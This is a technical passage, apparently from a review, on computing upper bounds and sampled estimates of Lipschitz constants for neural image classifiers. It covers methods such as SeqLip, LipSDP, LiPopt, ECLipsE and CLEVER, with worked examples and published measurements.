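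Gram iteration approaches from above instead. It starts with $G_0=W$ and computes $G_{t+1}=G_t^{\top}G_t$, which squares the spectral norm at each step. The Frobenius norm $\|G\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is at least the spectral norm and at most $\sqrt r$ times as large, where $r$ is the rank of $W$. It follows that

$$\|W\|_2\;\le\;\|G_t\|_F^{1/2^t}\;\le\;r^{1/2^{t+1}}\,\|W\|_2 .$$

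For a matrix of rank 1,000, the bound is at most 5.5% too high after six steps and 0.34% after ten. For a convolution with circular padding, one can apply the same steps to each of the small Fourier matrices.

Rounding can also invalidate a certificate. A computed norm may be slightly below the exact one unless the program rounds every step upwards or adds an allowance for the error. The classifier also rounds, so the function that runs differs slightly from the one the proof covers. For example, a network that adds 10,000 to its input and then subtracts it again has constant 1 in exact arithmetic. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near 10,000 are about 0.001 apart, so two inputs 0.00000006 apart can give outputs 0.001 apart, a ratio of more than 16,000.

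A certificate can account for rounding error if rounding changes each logit by at most a known η. Rounding may make the measured margin $\hat m$ up to 2η too large at the original image, and may reduce the computed margin at the altered image by up to another 2η. The safe radius is therefore $(\hat m-4\eta)/(\sqrt2L)$.

### Why the product bound is loose

A perfectly computed product bound may still be far above L, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next layer stretches most. The identity

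$$\mathrm{relu}(x)+\mathrm{relu}(-x)=|x|$$

gives a small example. The first layer is $W_1=(1,-1)^{\top}$ and the second is $W_2=(1,1)$. Each has spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2, although the constant of $|x|$ is 1. The second layer stretches most when both hidden values rise together. For any nonzero $x$, though, only one of the two ReLUs passes on a small change.

Taking the absolute value again changes nothing, so a chain of $k$ such blocks still computes $|x|$ and has constant 1. The product bound for the chain is $2^k$, or about $10^{15}$ for 50 blocks. Merging the last layer of each block with the first layer of the next doesn't change this bound, because each merged matrix has spectral norm 2.

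Scaman and Virmaux found the same growth with depth in trained networks. Their networks had two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, so the largest slope on a fine grid of inputs is close to the true maximum. With four layers, the product bound was 33, which is 5 times the largest slope on the grid (6.6). With ten layers, the bound was 19,248, more than 1,100 times the largest slope (17.1).

### Exact computation is NP-hard

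In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, each hidden neuron either passes on a small change or blocks it. If σ is the pattern of these states, written as ones and zeros, the Jacobian is $W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)\,W_1$. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of this matrix over every σ that some input produces. With 100 hidden neurons, there may be up to $2^{100}\approx1.3\times10^{30}$ patterns.

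Scaman and Virmaux prove that deciding whether L is below a given value is NP-hard even for these networks. No algorithm can do it for every such network in a time that grows only polynomially with the network's size, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof builds a network whose steepest slope solves a known hard problem. Let $W_2$ be a row of ones and let $h_1,\dots,h_n$ be the columns of $W_1$. The squared slope for pattern σ is then

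$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i^{\top}\sigma)^2 .$$

Maximising such a sum over σ with entries between 0 and 1 is NP-hard, and the maximum is always reached at some pattern of ones and zeros. If the columns are linearly independent, each such pattern occurs for some input, so the maximum is the squared Lipschitz constant.

The theorem is about the worst case, so the constant of a particular network may still be easy to compute. An upper bound can also be close to L without equalling it. The tighter methods below differ mainly in which patterns of slopes they allow.

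### SeqLip: one activation layer at a time

For a deeper network, the Jacobian is

$$W_KD_{K-1}W_{K-1}\cdots D_1W_1 ,$$

where the diagonal matrix $D_k$ holds the slopes of the activations in layer $k$. SeqLip, also by Scaman and Virmaux, allows these slopes to be any numbers between 0 and 1, whether or not an input produces them. It then splits the product into one factor for each activation layer. The singular value decomposition $W_k=U_k\Sigma_kV_k^{\top}$ separates a matrix into two rotations (or reflections) and a set of stretching factors, $\Sigma_k$. With it, the bound becomes

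$$L\;\le\;\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\;\max_{D_k}\big\|S_{k+1}V_{k+1}^{\top}D_kU_kS_k\big\|_2 ,$$

where $S_k$ is $\Sigma_k$ for the first and last layers and its square root for the others.

For the chain of absolute values, every factor equals 1, so SeqLip gives the exact constant at any depth. SeqLip tightens the bound whenever the activations can't align one layer's strongest output direction with the next layer's strongest input direction. If the two directions are random, the layers are wide, and each layer stretches one direction much more than any other, the improvement approaches a factor of π per activation layer, which would be nearly 100 in total for five linear layers with four activation layers between them.

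The gains were smaller in trained networks. For a ten-layer convolutional network on MNIST, SeqLip lowered the figure from 4.5 million to 820,000. For AlexNet it went from 36.2 million to 5.45 million. (If the larger figure counts AlexNet's max-pooling layers as 1, a valid product bound would be about 290 million.)

Neither of the lower figures is guaranteed to be an upper bound. For layers with up to about 20 neurons, SeqLip can try every pattern of ones and zeros. For larger layers, Scaman and Virmaux use a greedy search, which may miss the maximum and return too small a number. In the convolutional networks, they also keep only the 200 largest singular values of each layer, which can lower the result further. The greedy search was within 1% of the maximum wherever they could check it, but that doesn't prove it is as close for AlexNet.

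### LipSDP: replacing activations with inequalities

LipSDP, by Fazlyab and colleagues, gives a true upper bound without searching through patterns. Compare two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$. Let $\Delta z_i$ be the resulting difference in what enters hidden neuron $i$, and $\Delta h_i$ the difference in what leaves it. Since the slope of ReLU between any two points is from 0 to 1,

$$\Delta h_i\,(\Delta z_i-\Delta h_i)\;\ge\;0 .$$

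Give each neuron a multiplier $\lambda_i\ge0$ and add up these inequalities. The bound $L\le\sqrt\rho$ follows if, for every possible $\Delta x$ and $\Delta h$,

$$\|\Delta y\|_2^2-\rho\,\|\Delta x\|_2^2+2\sum_i\lambda_i\,\Delta h_i(\Delta z_i-\Delta h_i)\;\le\;0 ,$$

where $\Delta y=W_2\Delta h$ is the change in the output. The sum can't be negative, so this condition forces $\|\Delta y\|_2^2\le\rho\|\Delta x\|_2^2$. With $T=\mathrm{diag}(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n)$, the condition says that the matrix

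$$M(\rho,T)=\begin{pmatrix}-\rho I & W_1^{\top}T\\ TW_1 & -2T+W_2^{\top}W_2\end{pmatrix}$$

has no positive eigenvalue. Finding the multipliers that allow the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program (SDP), a kind of optimisation problem in which every local minimum is also a global one.

For the $|x|$ network, take $T=I$ and ρ = 1. Then

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1&-1\\1&-1&1\\-1&1&-1\end{pmatrix}=-vv^{\top},\qquad v=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

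For any vector $w$, $w^{\top}Mw=-(v^{\top}w)^2\le 0$, so the bound is 1, which is the true constant. LipSDP can also split a deep network into pieces and multiply their bounds. Splitting the chain of 50 absolute values into its blocks gives $1^{50}=1$, compared with $2^{50}$ from the product bound.

The original paper describes three versions of $T$. The cheapest, LipSDP-Layer, has one multiplier per layer, and LipSDP-Neuron has one per neuron. The third version, LipSDP-Network, adds multipliers for pairs of neurons and is invalid. It assumes that the inequality for a single neuron also holds for the difference between two neurons:

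$$(\Delta h_i-\Delta h_j)\big[(\Delta z_i-\Delta z_j)-(\Delta h_i-\Delta h_j)\big]\;\ge\;0 .$$

Suppose the input to neuron $i$ rises from 0 to 1, while the input to neuron $j$ rises from −1 to 0. Both inputs rise by 1, but neuron $i$'s ReLU output rises by 1 and neuron $j$'s stays at 0. The left-hand side is then 1 × (0 − 1) = −1, so the inequality fails.

The resulting bound can be far below the true Lipschitz constant. The function relu(x) − relu(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 1. For this network, a pairwise multiplier of 1/2 satisfies the matrix condition for every positive ρ, which would imply that the function's output never changes. The diagonal choice $T=I$ gives the correct value, 1. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) points to counterexamples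 in earlier work and uses only diagonal multipliers.

The mistake doesn't affect the comparison with other methods on MNIST, because Fazlyab and colleagues used the two diagonal versions for it. On networks with five hidden layers, LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than SeqLip. The paper doesn't establish its stronger claim, that the bounds almost equal the true constants, because it treats the norm of the product $W_K\cdots W_1$ as a lower bound on L. The network has that slope only where every neuron is on, and there may be no such input.

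For example, relu(x − 1) − relu(−x − 1) has constant 1, because its two neurons are never on together. The product of its weight matrices is 2. If both offsets are changed to +1, both neurons are on for x between −1 and 1, and the constant is 2. LipSDP's condition contains the weights but not the offsets, so it has to give 2 in both cases.

Computation time rises steeply with width. For one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds with 500 neurons and 12 minutes with 3,000. The largest network that Fazlyab and colleagues handled had 500 layers of 100 neurons. They split it into five-layer pieces, and LipSDP-Neuron then took about 12 minutes and LipSDP-Layer about 4. They suggest treating a convolutional network as a large fully connected one, but this makes the optimization problem much bigger because it doesn't exploit the repeated filters.

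### LiPopt: polynomials and the largest pixel change

LipSDP measures changes in $\ell_2$. For MNIST images, converting its bound to $\ell_\infty$ multiplies it by 28, the square root of the number of pixels (784). LiPopt, introduced in *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020), bounds the $\ell_\infty$ constant directly. It also lets each activation slope vary independently between 0 and 1, but treats all the layers together.

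For a network with one output, the slope in a given direction is a polynomial in the activation slopes and the entries of the direction. To prove that it never exceeds λ, LiPopt writes the difference between λ and the polynomial as a sum of terms that can't be negative. In the $|x|$ network, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the slopes of the two ReLUs. The network's slope is $s_1-s_2$, and

$$1-(s_1-s_2)=(1-s_1)+s_2 .$$

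Both terms on the right are nonnegative when the slopes are between 0 and 1, so the network's slope is at most 1. The same argument with the signs reversed shows it is at least −1. Latorre and colleagues assume differentiable activations, which excludes ReLU, but the bound depends only on the range of the slopes.

For larger networks, the terms are products of variables and of one minus those variables. A linear program, which is easier to solve than an SDP, finds the nonnegative weights on these terms that give the smallest λ. Allowing products of more variables can tighten the bound, but the program grows quickly. For MNIST and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, there are about 1.5 million terms with up to two factors and 930 million with up to three. LiPopt reduces these numbers by leaving out products of variables that the network doesn't connect.

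Latorre and colleagues tested LiPopt on an MNIST network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, after removing 95% of the weights. For the score of the digit 8, the product bound was 691.5, while LiPopt gave 94.6 with up to three factors and 88.3 with up to four. The steepest slope among 50,000 random inputs was 84.2. The true constant must be at least that large, so the tightest bound was at most 5% too high.

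### Exact constants for a small region

All these methods allow patterns of slopes that no image produces. Jordan and Dimakis exclude them with a mixed-integer program, in which each ReLU has a variable equal to 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Linear constraints tie these variables to the weights, the offsets and the region of allowed inputs. A solver searches for the pattern that satisfies the constraints and has the largest Jacobian norm, with input changes measured in the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm. For the function relu(x − 1) − relu(−x − 1), the program would return 1 instead of 2, because the two neurons are never on together.

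Since the general problem is NP-hard, the search can take exponentially long. A small region helps because many neurons stay on or off throughout it, which leaves fewer patterns to examine. The solver splits the problem into cases and keeps an upper bound on those it hasn't finished, so stopping early still gives a valid but looser upper bound.

### ECLipsE: one layer at a time

The ECLipsE methods make LipSDP faster for deep networks. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, extend their own 2024 algorithm from global constants to local ones. Both algorithms exploit the fact that LipSDP's matrix links only neighbouring layers, so the condition can be checked by eliminating one layer at a time, as in solving a system of linear equations. For ReLU and diagonal multipliers $\Lambda_i$, the steps are

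$$M_0=I,\qquad M_i=\Lambda_i-\tfrac14\,\Lambda_iW_iM_{i-1}^{-1}W_i^{\top}\Lambda_i ,$$

and if every $M_i$ has only positive eigenvalues, then $L^2$ is at most the largest eigenvalue of $W_KM_{K-1}^{-1}W_K^{\top}$.

The elimination is exact, but the method no longer chooses all the multipliers jointly, because it fixes those of each layer before moving on to later ones. It can fix them by solving a small SDP for each layer or by using a formula that needs no SDP. For the $|x|$ network, the formula gives a bound of √2, while the small SDPs can give bounds as close to 1 as desired. In either case, the computation time grows in proportion to the number of layers.

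The local version also uses the size of the region. At each layer, it bounds a neuron's input by taking the input's value at the centre of the region and adding and subtracting the radius times its Lipschitz bound. If the value is 3, the bound is 20 and the radius is 0.1, the input stays between 1 and 5. The neuron's ReLU is then on throughout the region and can be treated as linear there.

For smooth activations, the method narrows the range of possible slopes. The general rule is sound, but the paper's formula for tanh fails when the input range contains zero. For inputs between −1 and 2, it gives a maximum slope of 0.42, but the slope at zero is 1. A program using this formula could therefore compute an upper bound that is too low.

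Xu and Sivaranjani tested random networks with up to 70 layers of 120 neurons, but only five inputs. In a 30-layer network, the product bound was 3 × 10¹⁰, while the slope at the centre of the region was 0.0015. The local bound fell to nearly this slope when the region's radius was small enough. On a regularised MNIST network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, local bounds gave certified radii on average 6.14 times those from the product bound.

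The SDP solvers sometimes fail because of limited numerical precision, so the algorithm checks each solution against the matrix condition. If a solution fails the check, the algorithm falls back on a simpler method, and ultimately on the closed formula. The check can still miss a very small error unless it allows for its own rounding.

### Networks of ImageNet size

The product bound can be computed for an ImageNet classifier, since it needs only one norm per layer. The tighter methods are hard to apply because the layers are so large. On a standard 224 × 224 image, the first convolution of ResNet-50 produces 802,816 values. For ECLipsE, the matrix $M_1$ would have that many rows and columns, and storing its inverse in full for the next step would take about 5 terabytes at 64-bit precision. Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional and residual networks to future work.

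LipDiff, a 2024 method, replaces the SDP solver with an eigenvalue optimisation that uses much less memory. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, however, it gave the loosest bounds of the methods compared on small networks, and its bounds on large networks were higher than the product bound. Xu and Sivaranjani also mention bound propagation as a scalable way to get local bounds. It calculates ranges for the neurons' values and slopes and passes them from layer to layer.

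ul Abdeen and colleagues report experiments on ImageNet with a training method that splits LipSDP into a separate condition for each layer. The condition asks for the smallest τ such that $\tau I-W_k^{\top}W_k$ has no negative eigenvalue. The answer is $\|W_k\|_2^2$, so combining the layers gives the product bound again. To save memory, the method projects the constraints onto random low-dimensional subspaces. A condition that holds on a subspace may fail outside it, so certifying the trained network still requires an upper bound on each layer's full spectral norm.

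## How is the constant estimated from samples?

The tighter upper bounds are hard to compute for large networks, so researchers often measure slopes instead. They evaluate the network or its derivative at chosen images and report the steepest slope they find. Since L is the largest possible slope, every sampled slope is a lower bound on L.

A lower bound can refute an assumed constant. If a proof assumes L = 10 and one pair of images has a ratio of 16, the proof doesn't apply to that network. But the network may be steeper between the samples, so the bound can't support a guarantee. A better algorithm can't remove this problem in general. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, Jordan and Dimakis prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ constant of every ReLU network to within a factor that grows almost in proportion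 to the network's size.

Software can occasionally return a slope that the network doesn't have. Jordan and Dimakis give the example $2x-\mathrm{relu}(x)+\mathrm{relu}(-x)$, which equals $x$ and so has slope 1 everywhere. The deep-learning library PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so it returns 2 at $x=0$. Jordan and Dimakis show that almost all choices of weights rule out this kind of error.

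### The largest Jacobian norm over a dataset

Khromov and Singh compute the Jacobian norm at each image in a dataset and take the largest. For an ImageNet classifier, each Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. They calculate that evaluating all 1.2 million training images would take almost as much computation as training the network, so they use 200,000 images for ResNet-50.

Power iteration, described earlier for single layers, also works for the Jacobian of a whole network. A Jacobian-vector product carries a change $v$ in the image forward through the network to give $Jv$, and backpropagation then gives $J^{\top}Jv$. For the two-pixel classifier from the first section, starting with a change to only the first pixel gives successive values of 5, 6.67 and 6.71 for $\|Jv\|_2$. The last is correct to two decimals. Stopping early gives a smaller value, which is still a lower bound.

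Khromov and Singh checked whether the largest slope at a training point is close to the largest slope elsewhere. In a toy problem with two inputs, the largest slope was 135.8 among the training points and 144.2 among a million points spread over the whole domain. They attribute the small difference to the network being steepest near its decision boundary, which runs close to the training data. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, they blended the 1,000 steepest images with one another, and the slopes rose by less than a factor of two. This second check is much weaker evidence about the steepest slope an attacker could find, because blends of photographs explore only a tiny part of the space around an ImageNet image, whereas a million points can densely cover a two-dimensional domain.

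### Pairs of images and gradient ascent

Slopes between pairs of images don't require derivatives, but they tend to underestimate the constant because each slope averages the rate of change along the line between two images. If the scores change at a rate of 100 for a distance of 0.05 and stay constant for the rest of a line of length 10, the slope is 0.5. There are also many pairs to compare, since the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images form 1.25 billion. Khromov and Singh found that slopes between pairs gave worse estimates than Jacobian norms.

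In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested a 1996 method that estimates the constant by extrapolating from the slopes between sampled pairs of inputs. For a small CIFAR-10 network, dividing the margin by the estimated slope gave an average safe distance of 2.50, but an attack needed a distance of only 0.37 to produce a randomly chosen wrong class.

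A search can look for steep places directly by gradient ascent, which repeatedly alters the image to increase the slope. This fails for the logits of a ReLU network because the Jacobian is constant within each linear region, so a small change to the image doesn't change the slope at all. One solution is to move two images at once and maximise

$$\frac{\|f(x)-f(y)\|_2}{\|x-y\|_2}.$$

This ratio usually changes as the images move, and every pair the search visits gives a lower bound on the constant. The search needs a minimum distance between the images because rounding can create huge false slopes between images that are very close together.

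### Adversarial examples as measurements

An adversarial attack is also a search for a steep direction. The label flip in the ResNet-56 example put a lower bound on L, and the full change in the margin can give a stronger one. Suppose a perturbation of $\ell_2$ norm 0.5 moves the margin from 6 to −2, where a negative margin means that another class now leads. The margin has changed by 8, so its slope must be at least 8/0.5 = 16 somewhere on the line between the two images. Since the margin's constant is at most $\sqrt2L$, the logits must have

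$$L\;\ge\;\frac{16}{\sqrt2}\approx 11.3 .$$

The bound also holds for the local constant on the ball of radius 0.5 around the original image, because the whole line segment lies inside that ball. Knowing only that the label flipped would give a weaker bound, 6/0.5 = 12 for the margin and 8.5 for L. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes therefore gives a weaker bound on L than one that uses its whole perturbation budget to push the margin down.

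Failed attacks also provide measurements. If the same perturbation had lowered the margin only from 6 to 5, it would have shown a slope of at least 2.

### When only an API's probabilities are visible

An outsider who can only query a service has to use finite differences. For one class probability $p$ and a direction $v$ of length 1, the estimate is

$$\frac{|p(x+hv)-p(x)|}{h}.$$

Rounding the answers can make the estimate too low or too high. Suppose the service gives four decimal places, the true slope is 0.01 and the step $h$ is 0.001. The probability changes by 0.00001, so the two answers are usually identical and the estimate is zero. If the change happens to cross a rounding threshold, the answers differ by 0.0001 and the estimate is 0.1, ten times too high. Subtracting 0.0001 from the observed difference before dividing restores a valid lower bound, with negative results replaced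 by zero. A larger step reduces the effect of rounding but averages the slope over a longer distance. If the service accepts only whole grey levels, the smallest step in one pixel value is 1/255, or about 0.004.

The direction matters even more, because in $d$ dimensions the slope along a random direction is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ of the steepest slope. This is 1/55 for CIFAR-10 and 1/388 for ImageNet. Changing one input value at a time recovers the whole gradient, but this takes 3,073 queries for a single CIFAR image.

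Probabilities can also be used to estimate the slope of the logits, because the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits. In the adversarial example above, if there are only two classes, the service reports 0.9975 for the original class before the perturbation and 0.1192 after it. Even with rounding error, the margin's slope must be at least 15.9. Using the probabilities directly gives a much weaker bound. The probability vector moves by 1.24, which is a slope of 2.48, and since softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz, L must be at least 4.97. Rounding makes the logarithm unreliable when a probability is very small. A reported 0.0001 could be anything from 0.00005 to 0.00015, and a reported 0.0000 puts no upper limit on the margin.

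### CLEVER: extrapolating to the steepest slope

Weng and colleagues tried to estimate the true maximum from a sample. For a given rival class $j$, their method, CLEVER, samples images uniformly from a ball around the original image and computes the gradient norm of $f_c-f_j$, the lead of the predicted class over the rival, at each one. In their experiments, they drew 500 batches of 1,024 images from a ball of radius 5 and kept the largest norm from each batch.

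Extreme-value theory describes the distribution of such maxima. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the rescaled maxima of larger and larger batches settle into a distribution that isn't concentrated at one point, it must belong to one of three families. CLEVER assumes the reverse Weibull family, which has a finite upper endpoint $a$:

$$G(y)=\exp\!\Big[-\Big(\frac{a-y}{b}\Big)^{c}\Big]\quad\text{for } y<a,\qquad G(y)=1\quad\text{for } y\ge a .$$

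Here $b$ sets the spread and $c$ sets the shape. CLEVER fits the three parameters to the 500 maxima by maximum likelihood and uses $a$ as the local constant. The score is the lead divided by $a$, capped at 5. It would be a certified radius if $a$ were a true upper bound on the slope.

For ImageNet networks, the average scores were below the average size of the perturbations that Carlini and Wagner's attack, a strong method for finding small perturbations, needed to make the network predict a randomly chosen class.

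| Network | Average CLEVER score | Average attack size | Images with score above attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.299 | 0.647 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.439 | 0.603 | 2% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.466 | 0.595 | 23% |

The last column shows how often an attack succeeded within the distance estimated to be safe, which proves the estimate wrong. For ResNet-50, the full procedure took about 42 minutes per image and target class, at 5 seconds per batch, although Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave a similar score.

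In every setting, the maxima for at least 93% of images did not differ significantly from a reverse Weibull distribution. But a good fit to the sampled slopes is weak evidence about steep regions that the sample missed. In 3,072 dimensions, the chance that a uniformly drawn point of this ball lies within 4.5 of its centre is about $10^{-141}$. Almost every sample is therefore nearly 5 away from the image, while the attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet succeeded at average distances below 1. The theory also fits ReLU networks poorly. Weng and colleagues prove that with one hidden layer, the gradient norm takes only finitely many values. The maximum of a large enough batch is then almost certainly the largest of these values, so the distribution of the maxima doesn't approach a reverse Weibull distribution.

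### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network. The staircase rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels per unit, which hardly affects the predictions. Its slope is zero except at the jumps, so CLEVER almost certainly samples only zero gradients and rates the network as extremely robust. An attacker can still fool the network with changes large enough to cross the steps. This is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients do not show how an attacker could change its output.

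The staircase isn't Lipschitz, and CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz functions, so Goodfellow replaces the jumps with narrow ramps, which make the function Lipschitz with a very large constant. For CIFAR images, CLEVER samples about 1.6 billion pixel values, and one value on a ramp can reveal the steepness. To have a good chance of being missed, the ramps must fill no more than about one ten-billionth of each step. The 32-bit numbers that networks normally use can't represent ramps that narrow, so in practice the function would be a plain staircase again. Goodfellow's practical point doesn't depend on the ramps, because rounding can also turn small gradients into zeros, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

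In a possible example from the original experiments, replacing ReLU with a bounded version raised the average CLEVER score of an MNIST network from 1.23 to 2.57 for random target classes, while the average attack size fell slightly, from 2.01 to 1.92. The average score was then larger than the average perturbation that fooled the network. One likely reason is that the bounded ReLU is flat above its limit as well as below zero, so sampled gradients can vanish in more places.

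Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, reply that CLEVER is for designers with full access to the network. CLEVER uses logits, which avoids the vanishing gradients of a saturated softmax. A designer who knows about a staircase can apply it when computing the outputs but treat it as the identity during backpropagation. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with a filter that reduced each colour channel to eight levels. The average score for random targets fell from 0.356 to 0.262, so the filter no longer made the network look more robust.

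This answers the staircase example for a designer who knows where the staircase is. The estimate is still not a bound, though, and the slopes are now those of the network without the staircase. Weng and colleagues also accept that finite differences fail on such a network when an outsider can only query it. They propose a second version of CLEVER that uses curvature as well as slope, but it estimates the largest curvature by sampling, so it has the same weakness as the first.

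CLEVER's estimates can be too high or too low, as Jordan and Dimakis showed by computing the true local constants of small networks. On networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, the largest of a set of randomly sampled slopes was on average 42% too low, and CLEVER's estimate was 37% too low. On synthetic data, the largest slope was 33% too low, but CLEVER's estimate was 28% too high. Unlike the largest sampled slope, CLEVER's estimate can't refute an assumed value of L, because CLEVER extrapolates beyond the slopes it samples.

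*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) found better agreement, with CLEVER's estimates averaging about 1% below those of a guaranteed method. For one network, however, CLEVER's estimate was about 127 at one point in training and less than 4 at all the others, and only a guaranteed method could show whether the jump was real.

No sampling method with guarantees has since replaced CLEVER. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of estimation methods, still presents it as the main extreme-value approach and notes that it scales well but provides no certificate. For small networks, certified local bounds, such as those of Xu and Sivaranjani, are the sound alternative. For large networks, the largest Jacobian norm and the strongest available attack both give true lower bounds and are simpler than CLEVER.

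### What to report with an estimate

A report of a sampled Lipschitz constant should state the norms, pixel scale and output, as for any Lipschitz constant. It should also state the region, because a maximum over training images and a maximum over a ball around one image estimate different constants. The number of samples and the search method show how thorough the search for a steeper slope was. For the adversarial example above, a complete report might be: "The $\ell_2$ constant of the logits, for pixels from 0 to 1, is at least 11.3 within 0.5 of this test image, according to one run of a 1,000-step attack."

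Weng and colleagues suggest doubling the number of batches to see whether the score changes, a check that is useful for any sampled maximum. If the value keeps rising, the search is unfinished, but a stable value may only mean that the method keeps missing the same steep region. A stronger test is to repeat the search with a different method, such as an attack after random sampling.

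## How large is the constant in ordinary trained classifiers?

Near some training images, the logits of ordinary image classifiers change by hundreds of times the $\ell_2$ change in the image. Khromov and Singh made the broadest set of measurements. For each network, they took the largest Jacobian norm at the training images as a lower bound on L and the product bound as an upper bound, measuring both images and logits in $\ell_2$.

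They studied fully connected networks, convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers. Their datasets ranged from MNIST1D, which has 4,000 training signals of 40 numbers each, to MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet. For most of the smaller networks, they averaged the results of four training runs and aimed to stop each run when the gradient of the loss was close to zero. They wanted to study networks without explicit regularisation, but they trained their ResNet-50 with a small weight decay, which penalises large weights.

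### Slopes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table shows the steepest slopes that Khromov and Singh found in five-layer convolutional networks, each trained once on CIFAR-10. Width is the number of channels in the first layer. For the last two columns, they attacked each training image with a perturbation of $\ell_2$ size up to 0.5, then measured the slope at the attacked image and the average slope between it and the original.

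| Width | Parameters | At training images | At attacked images | Between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,985 | 148 | 140 | 118 |
| 7 | 19,271 | 634 | 658 | 507 |
| 10 | 38,870 | 756 | 739 | 601 |
| 20 | 153,340 | 172 | 173 | 141 |
| 30 | 343,410 | 124 | 129 | 103 |
| 40 | 609,080 | 106 | 102 | 87 |

The last column shows that the steepness extends beyond isolated points. In the network of width 40, the logits change at an average rate of 87 along an entire perturbation, so a perturbation of the full size of 0.5 moves them by about 43.

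For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the largest slope averaged 220 over random subsets of 50,000 training images and 262 over subsets of 400,000. The errors Khromov and Singh report for these subsets imply a largest slope of about 279 over the whole training set. These slopes are for standardised inputs. With the usual ImageNet standard deviations of 0.224 to 0.229, the constant is at least 279/0.229 ≈ 1,200 for pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

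For ResNet-50, the product bound is about 40 orders of magnitude above the lower bound. It is already around 10²⁷ before training. Results on random networks help to explain this. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, study fully connected networks with one output, random Gaussian weights and no offsets. With $d$ inputs and $H$ hidden layers, they prove that the $\ell_2$ constant is very likely to be

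$$\sqrt{d\,\ln(eH)}$$

up to a constant factor. Going from one hidden layer to 50 multiplies this expression by only 2.2. But in their setup each large square weight matrix has a spectral norm of about 2.83, so 50 such layers multiply the product bound by about 4 × 10²². The theorem requires networks far wider than real ones, with a width of at least the order of $dH^6$, so it gives only a rough picture of ResNet-50.

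The theorem also covers other norms. For $\ell_\infty$ inputs, the constant grows like $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$. Up to a constant factor, random networks therefore have the largest $\ell_\infty$ constant that their $\ell_2$ constant allows.

*Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) reports much smaller sampled slopes. Its estimates are usually close to 1 and never above 14, while its products of weight norms range from 10¹² to 10²³. One reason is that it measures the change in the output by its largest entry. Another is probably that the outputs are probabilities, which softmax makes much flatter than logits. The evidence for this is that the paper compares its slopes with those the training labels require, which makes sense only if the outputs and labels are on the same scale.

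Ordinary training produces functions that are steeper than the labels require. The two closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are about 2.75 apart in $\ell_2$. A function that moves one class score from 0 to 1 over that distance needs a slope of 1/2.75 ≈ 0.36. The paper's unregularised CIFAR-10 network had a slope of 13.7, about 38 times as steep.

### How close is the lower bound to the true constant?

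Khromov and Singh argue that the largest slope at the training images is close to the largest slope anywhere near the data. In the two-dimensional example described earlier, dense sampling raised the estimate of the largest slope by only 6%, to 144.2, while the product bound was 389.1. Sampling a square with twice the side length gave 144.2 again.

They found similar agreement in two larger settings. On MNIST1D, they added the test signals and a million blends of pairs of signals, and the largest slope stayed much closer to the lower bound than to the product bound. On CIFAR-10, moving to the attacked images raised the largest slope by at most 4.5% and lowered it for three of the six networks. In another MNIST1D experiment, adding the largest training slope to the loss as a penalty lowered the test loss but hardly changed the product bound, which suggests that the sampled slope is more informative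 than the product bound.

The evidence for ImageNet is weaker. Khromov and Singh measured ResNet-18's slope halfway between pairs of the 1,000 images where it was steepest. These midpoints lie in a space of at most 999 dimensions, out of 150,528 for an ImageNet image. The slopes increased by less than a factor of 2, which Khromov and Singh contrast with the huge gap to the product bound. The midpoints are therefore far less steep than the product bound allows, but these measurements don't limit the slope at images they didn't test.

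They didn't report an attack on the ImageNet networks, and their CIFAR-10 attack searched for images with a high loss, which need not be where the network is steepest. The largest slope they found for ResNet-18 also rose by 13 or 14 with each doubling of the number of images from 50,000 to 400,000, so new photographs would probably reveal steeper slopes.

Jordan and Dimakis computed the constant exactly for small digit classifiers and found that it was about 1.7 times the largest sampled slope. A similar factor is plausible for larger networks, but nobody has shown that it holds for ImageNet classifiers. The measured values are therefore good evidence that L is large, but much weaker evidence that L is no larger than measured.

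### Why the constant grows during training

In Khromov and Singh's experiments, training made networks much steeper. In one run of an MNIST1D network with 256 hidden units, the largest slope was 0.37 before training, 9.9 after 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set) and 24.2 at the end. Averaged over four runs, the lower bound grew 63-fold and the product bound 66-fold. With 65,536 hidden units, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the product bound 10-fold.

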